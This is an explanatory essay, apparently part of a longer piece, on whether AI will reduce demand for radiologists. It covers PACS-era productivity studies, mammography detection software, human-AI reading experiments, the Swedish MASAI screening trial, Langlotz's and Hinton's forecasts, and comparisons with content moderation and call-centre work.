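The switch from film to digital images in the 1990s and 2000s is the closest precedent for faster reading. Mousa describes a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. The figures match those of a study led by Luigi Lepanto, but Ridley (2003), in *RIS-PACS integration delivers improved interpretation, reporting times*, places Lepanto at the University of Montreal Hospital. An early version of Lepanto's study, *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation* (Lepanto, Paré and colleagues, 2005), gives the same gain for X-rays but only 46% for CT, and notes that the CT gain coincided with the arrival of faster, multi-slice scanners.

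Hospitals use a system called PACS to store and view digital scans. Researchers found that Massachusetts General Hospital became more productive after installing it, but they found no effect at New York University's medical centre, according to Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement*. Over a longer period, from 1992 to 2007, output per American radiologist rose 70%, according to AuntMinnie's *PACS drives 70% growth in radiologist productivity, study finds*.

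Even so, Mousa writes, no radiologists were laid off, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. At one hospital that went digital in 2003, monthly scans increased by 30% and the number of radiologists by 15% between 2002 and 2006, according to AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*. The hospital needed more radiologists even though each scan took less of their time.

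Going digital probably caused some of the growth in scans. At the Baltimore hospital, scans per inpatient day rose by 82% after the change, compared with 38% at a similar hospital in Philadelphia that still used film. The national figure of 60% is less certain. AuntMinnie's *Imaging utilization growth hits the brakes* reports that imaging per person among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, grew by 4.1% a year from 1998 to 2005 and 1.4% a year from 2005 to 2008. At those rates, imaging per person grew by about 27% between 2000 and 2008.

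The growth then stopped, although hospitals kept their digital systems. Use of CT and MRI rose from 64 per 1,000 people in 2000 to 120 in 2008, then fell to 109 in 2009, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Researchers*. AuntMinnie's *Study documents decline in imaging use since 2001* shows little or no growth for most types of advanced imaging in Medicare between 2009 and 2014.

Frank Levy, one of the economists behind the task model, studied the slowdown with David Lee of GE Healthcare. MIT News reported that they blamed it mainly on insurance. Patients had to pay more themselves, and insurers increasingly required doctors to get approval before ordering a scan. Faster reading makes more scans possible, but insurers can still refuse to pay for them.

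### Why AI did not cause today's demand

The current shortage of radiologists may have causes other than AI. The radiology experts in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a republished CNN article, point to an ageing population and doctors' growing use of imaging in diagnosis. In the same article, Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, credits AI with "increasing demand" for radiologists' services, which is close to saying that AI makes reading cheaper and so creates more of it.

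Their explanation is more convincing because AI can set off a Jevons effect only if it first saves radiologists' time, and so far it has saved little. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses on a Pushkin podcast why AI still hasn't made radiologists faster or more productive. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

Other causes would have raised demand for scans anyway. People aged 65 and over have scans at least twice as often as younger people, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The American College of Radiology also lists overuse of imaging, more insured patients and a wider range of uses. Each scan also contains more images than before. In one department, the average CT study had 109 images in 1999 and 774 in 2012, so the rise in scans understates the rise in images radiologists have to look at.

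So the fourth premise has been false so far, but mostly because AI has removed little work. If software begins to read many scans without a radiologist, then to keep the number of radiologists from falling, demand will have to grow much faster than it needed to in the past decade.

### What radiologists' survival implies for other workers

Commentators have called radiologists the canary in the coal mine for AI and jobs. A live canary is good evidence that the air is safe, although a dead one may have been killed by something other than gas. Radiologists' main task looked unusually easy for AI to take over, so Gans reasons that the profession's survival should make people more confident about less exposed jobs. He calls the case very informative, though not a perfect signal.

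The argument depends on radiologists having faced being replaced by software, and for the most part they haven't. American hospitals still generally can't let software read scans alone, so the past ten years have tested software as an aid to radiologists much more than as a replacement for them.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chip company that profits from the spread of AI, distinguishes the tasks in a job from its purpose. In an interview reported in 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), he argues that AI can analyse images better than people, but that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients. He says automated reading lets hospitals treat more people, which creates demand for more doctors. Similarly, he argues that if AI wrote 90% of all code, software engineers' purpose would still be to invent products and solve problems. Huang accepts that some workers may lose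 income or bargaining power before new opportunities appear.

The distinction between a task and a job explains why a job can outlast its most visible task, but it can't be used to predict how many people will do that job. A remote reader and a hospital radiologist both aim to diagnose disease, yet fully automating scan reading would affect them very differently. Huang's conclusion about employment depends on how much work remains and how much demand grows, and a job's purpose doesn't determine either one.

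In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, West (2025) argues that radiologists have legal protection that most workers lack. Patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist, and a hospital that did so would risk a lawsuit. Insurers' payments also tend to depend on a doctor's involvement. Better software may weaken some of this protection. But translators and programmers have no comparable licence, and a client who is satisfied with a machine's work can stop hiring them at any time. Most workers also can't count on an ageing population to keep raising demand for what they do.

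Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove, shows how far companies automate without these barriers. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of these decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. No doctor has to sign each decision, and a platform can usually restore a post it removed by mistake.

Even these figures measure how much of a task was automated, not how many jobs were lost. If machines make 94% of decisions, people make the other 6%, which would be as many as they made before automation if the total had grown about seventeenfold. Platforms may also use software to check posts that they would never have paid anyone to look at. To tell whether moderators lost work, one would need to know how many the companies employed before and after automation.

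## Radiologists who use AI: Langlotz's reply and Hinton's revisions

The best-known reply to Hinton came from the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz. On 27 November 2017, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago, he said that AI would never replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". The earliest published record of the line appears to be *RSNA 2017*, on the website of Stanford AIMI, the research centre he directs. He repeated it at the European Congress of Radiology in 2018, according to *Human, All Too Human?*, a review of AI in medical imaging. In 2019 he ended an editorial with it.

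### What the line claims

The line combines two claims. The first is that a radiologist working with AI does better than either does alone. The second is that radiologists who use AI will take the jobs of those who don't.

Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, argued mainly for radiologists working with AI. He compared AI to an autopilot, which handles the tedious parts of a flight while a pilot watches for faulty sensors. He also pointed to the range of diseases a radiologist must recognise. One catalogue of radiology diagnoses has nearly 20,000 terms, while researchers usually tested AI on one disease or a handful. He wrote that people and diagnostic software had done better together than apart since such software appeared, citing a 1989 evaluation of one program and a 2018 study of knee MRI.

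We can't tell from either claim how many radiologists hospitals will need. Suppose a department employs ten radiologists, and AI lets each user handle twice as many scans. The department will need five users if the number of scans stays the same and twenty if it quadruples, and Langlotz's line could be true in either case.

Langlotz's evidence about the number of jobs was a separate comparison with bank tellers. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 485,000 to 527,000. He added that the number of tellers had reached 638,000 by 2018, but that figure was a projection. The comparison doesn't show that tellers who used the machines replaced those who didn't.

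### Checking software that is usually right

In 2026 Langlotz repeated the line to Knowable Magazine. He imagined software that finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans, while radiologists find 90%. He argued that the software still shouldn't replace the radiologists, because people and machines make different mistakes, and a radiologist would catch some of the 5% the software missed.

The size of that gain depends on how the radiologist treats the software's marks. Out of 1,000 nodules, the radiologist alone finds 900 and the software alone finds 950. If their mistakes are unrelated, the software marks 95 of the 100 nodules the radiologist overlooks, so a radiologist who accepts every correct mark finds 995. But a radiologist who dismisses half of those 95 marks finds only about 948, slightly fewer than the software alone. The gain also shrinks if both tend to miss the same faint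 nodules.

Accepting every mark would also lead to errors, because some are false alarms. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the software. Her team talks to anyone who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

Checking the software's answers may be hardest for trainees. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) warns of "never-skilling", in which people who rely on AI from the start never learn to recognise its mistakes. To prevent this, Wu recommends reading each image before seeing the software's answer, an approach Xiao Wenbo also favours at the Zhejiang hospital.

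### Mammography software that found no extra cancers

Radiologists had already worked with software on a large scale before deep learning. Computer-aided detection marked suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. It did well in early trials. The FDA approved it in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Mousa reports that by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

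The results in ordinary clinics were poor. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 community clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. Mousa also describes a review that compared the software with a second human reader. The software led doctors to call back 10% more women without finding more cancers, while a second reader found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

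Langlotz called this history a cautionary tale in his 2019 editorial. He suggested that radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks because so many were false alarms.

A 2004 experiment points to the opposite problem, that readers trusted the software too much. Twenty breast screening specialists who read mammograms with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a different group who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark, which suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clear. Some of the gap may reflect a difference in skill between the groups. But *The message matters*, a study of how software should present its findings, cites several other experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

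### Better predictions without better diagnoses

Computer-aided detection was weak software, so its failure may be weak evidence about modern AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested radiologists with a deep learning model. The 227 radiologists, recruited through remote-reading companies, assessed chest X-rays from past patients in four setups: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave a probability for each possible medical condition. The researchers scored the radiologists' answers against the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

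The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions didn't make the participants more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, which supports the view that radiologists can use information that a model trained only on images doesn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own opinion. For example, suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. A faint shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The AI also reports 75%. If the AI used separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the two odds and reach 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI is responding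 to the same shadow, its report adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 75%.

A radiologist who gave the AI too little weight would lose some of its benefit but would still do better with it. Counting the same evidence twice can make the radiologist's diagnosis worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

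This is the clearest evidence against the teamwork claim, because the experiment compared radiologists, AI and the two together on the same task. The experiment doesn't show that the failure is permanent, because the model dates from 2019, the participants weren't treating the patients, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that assisted reading would suit many more cases if radiologists learned to combine the information correctly.

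### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden produced a much better result by using AI partly to decide which mammograms needed more attention. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software assigned each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

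Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, the average per mammogram fell from 2 to about 1.12, so about one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. These cancers are a good test of screening because they include the ones it missed.

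| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's summary highlights the 12% fall in interval cancers, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly met that standard.

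The improvement in sensitivity is statistically firmer. The percentages in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may help some women, but a few may have grown too slowly ever to do harm.

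MASAI is still strong evidence that radiologists with AI can match or beat radiologists without it. It can't show that they beat AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by software. The trial supports Langlotz on teamwork but is less reassuring about jobs, because the screening programme needed 44% fewer readings with AI. A country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram couldn't get that reduction by dropping the second reader.

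### Whether users have displaced non-users

There is much less evidence for the displacement claim. The closest comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have begun to check it less carefully. The patients' death rate didn't change.

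The number of scans rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same scans, roughly 40% fewer radiologists were reading them in a typical month. The hospitals may have given this work to a smaller group and moved the others to different scans, so the figures don't show that anyone lost a job.

None of these studies compares the careers of radiologists who use AI with those of radiologists who don't. The job market shows little sign of displacement so far. Many radiologists still weren't using AI in 2024, and the current shortage protects their jobs, so the claim will be easier to test if hospitals ever have more radiologists than they need.

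### How Hinton revised the forecast

By 2019 Langlotz counted Hinton among the experts who had changed their minds, citing Hinton's 2018 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. Hinton's better-known revision came in a May 2025 email to Lohr. He wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His new forecast was close to Langlotz's teamwork claim. He expected that in a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images, more accurately and much more efficiently.

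In *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, AuntMinnie welcomed this as an admission of error, but described the 2016 forecast as a claim that AI would do everything radiologists do. That claim is broader than Hinton's recorded remark.

A month later, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton explained why health care might escape the job losses he expected elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that he called demand for it "much more elastic", so if AI made doctors five times as efficient, people could have five times as much care. In that example, the number of doctors stays the same. For "mundane intellectual labor", he expected one person with an AI assistant to do the work of ten, according to Entrepreneur. That forecast is compatible with Langlotz's line, since the worker who uses AI would keep the job while the other nine lost theirs.

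In *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, a June 2026 episode of the Big Technology podcast, Kantrowitz asked Hinton about his radiology forecast. Hinton called the forecast "a bad prediction" (transcript, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). He said he had overlooked the elasticity of demand for scans and hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student with a medical degree and a doctorate on Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. The student didn't much like dealing with people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

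Hinton still expected AI to end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases". AI would then read most patients' scans on its own, which goes beyond the combination of AI and radiologist he had described a year earlier. Radiologists would keep their other work, such as discussing treatments with people. Asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

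His uncertainty is reasonable, because one of his two main points suggests fewer jobs for radiologists and the other suggests more. If AI reads nearly all scans, even a huge rise in scanning will create little reading for people, and the number of jobs will depend on how much radiologists' other work grows with scanning.

### Which revisions concede an error

In his comments on demand and on his former student, Hinton gave up two assumptions that his advice needed, about the number of scans and the content of the job. He also conceded the timing, saying in 2026 that he had been "way early". But his new forecast that AI will eventually read nearly all scans has no deadline, so no amount of delay could prove it wrong.

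Hinton's statement that he meant only image analysis narrows his original claim. It fits his 2016 prediction, but not his advice to stop training radiologists or his comment that there were already plenty of them. Both were about the workforce, and neither follows from a forecast about image analysis alone.

Hinton also told Kantrowitz that he hadn't thought of the forecast as a public statement, saying, "It was just a lecture at a hospital." Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the filmed remark came from a conference stage. Hinton mentioned a hospital talk at the conference too, so he was probably remembering a real lecture and forgetting the more famous one. According to Stanford AIMI, Langlotz said in his 2017 talk that the coyote comparison came from an interview with a *New Yorker* writer. If that is right, Hinton had also given the forecast to a national magazine.

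### Why Hinton expects call-centre workers to fare worse

Call centres are Hinton's main example of work without elastic demand. In June 2025 he said he would be "terrified" to work in one. That December he told CNN that AI was "already able to replace jobs in call centers" (Ma, 2025). In the 2026 interview he reasoned that people call to dispute a bill or find a cheaper plan, and that they won't call much more often just because calls become cheaper to answer. He also thought AI would give better answers than workers who are "poorly trained and badly paid", and he expected it to replace all of them.

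Kantrowitz objected with an argument he attributed to people who build AI for customer service. Companies used to keep calls short because their staff handled so many simple requests, such as password resets. Once AI handles those, staff can spend longer on difficult calls and do more for the business, and average call times are rising.

Longer calls could save some jobs. But if AI took 70% of calls and the total number of calls stayed the same, the remaining calls would have to last more than three times as long to save every job. The companies would also have to decide that the extra conversation was worth paying for.
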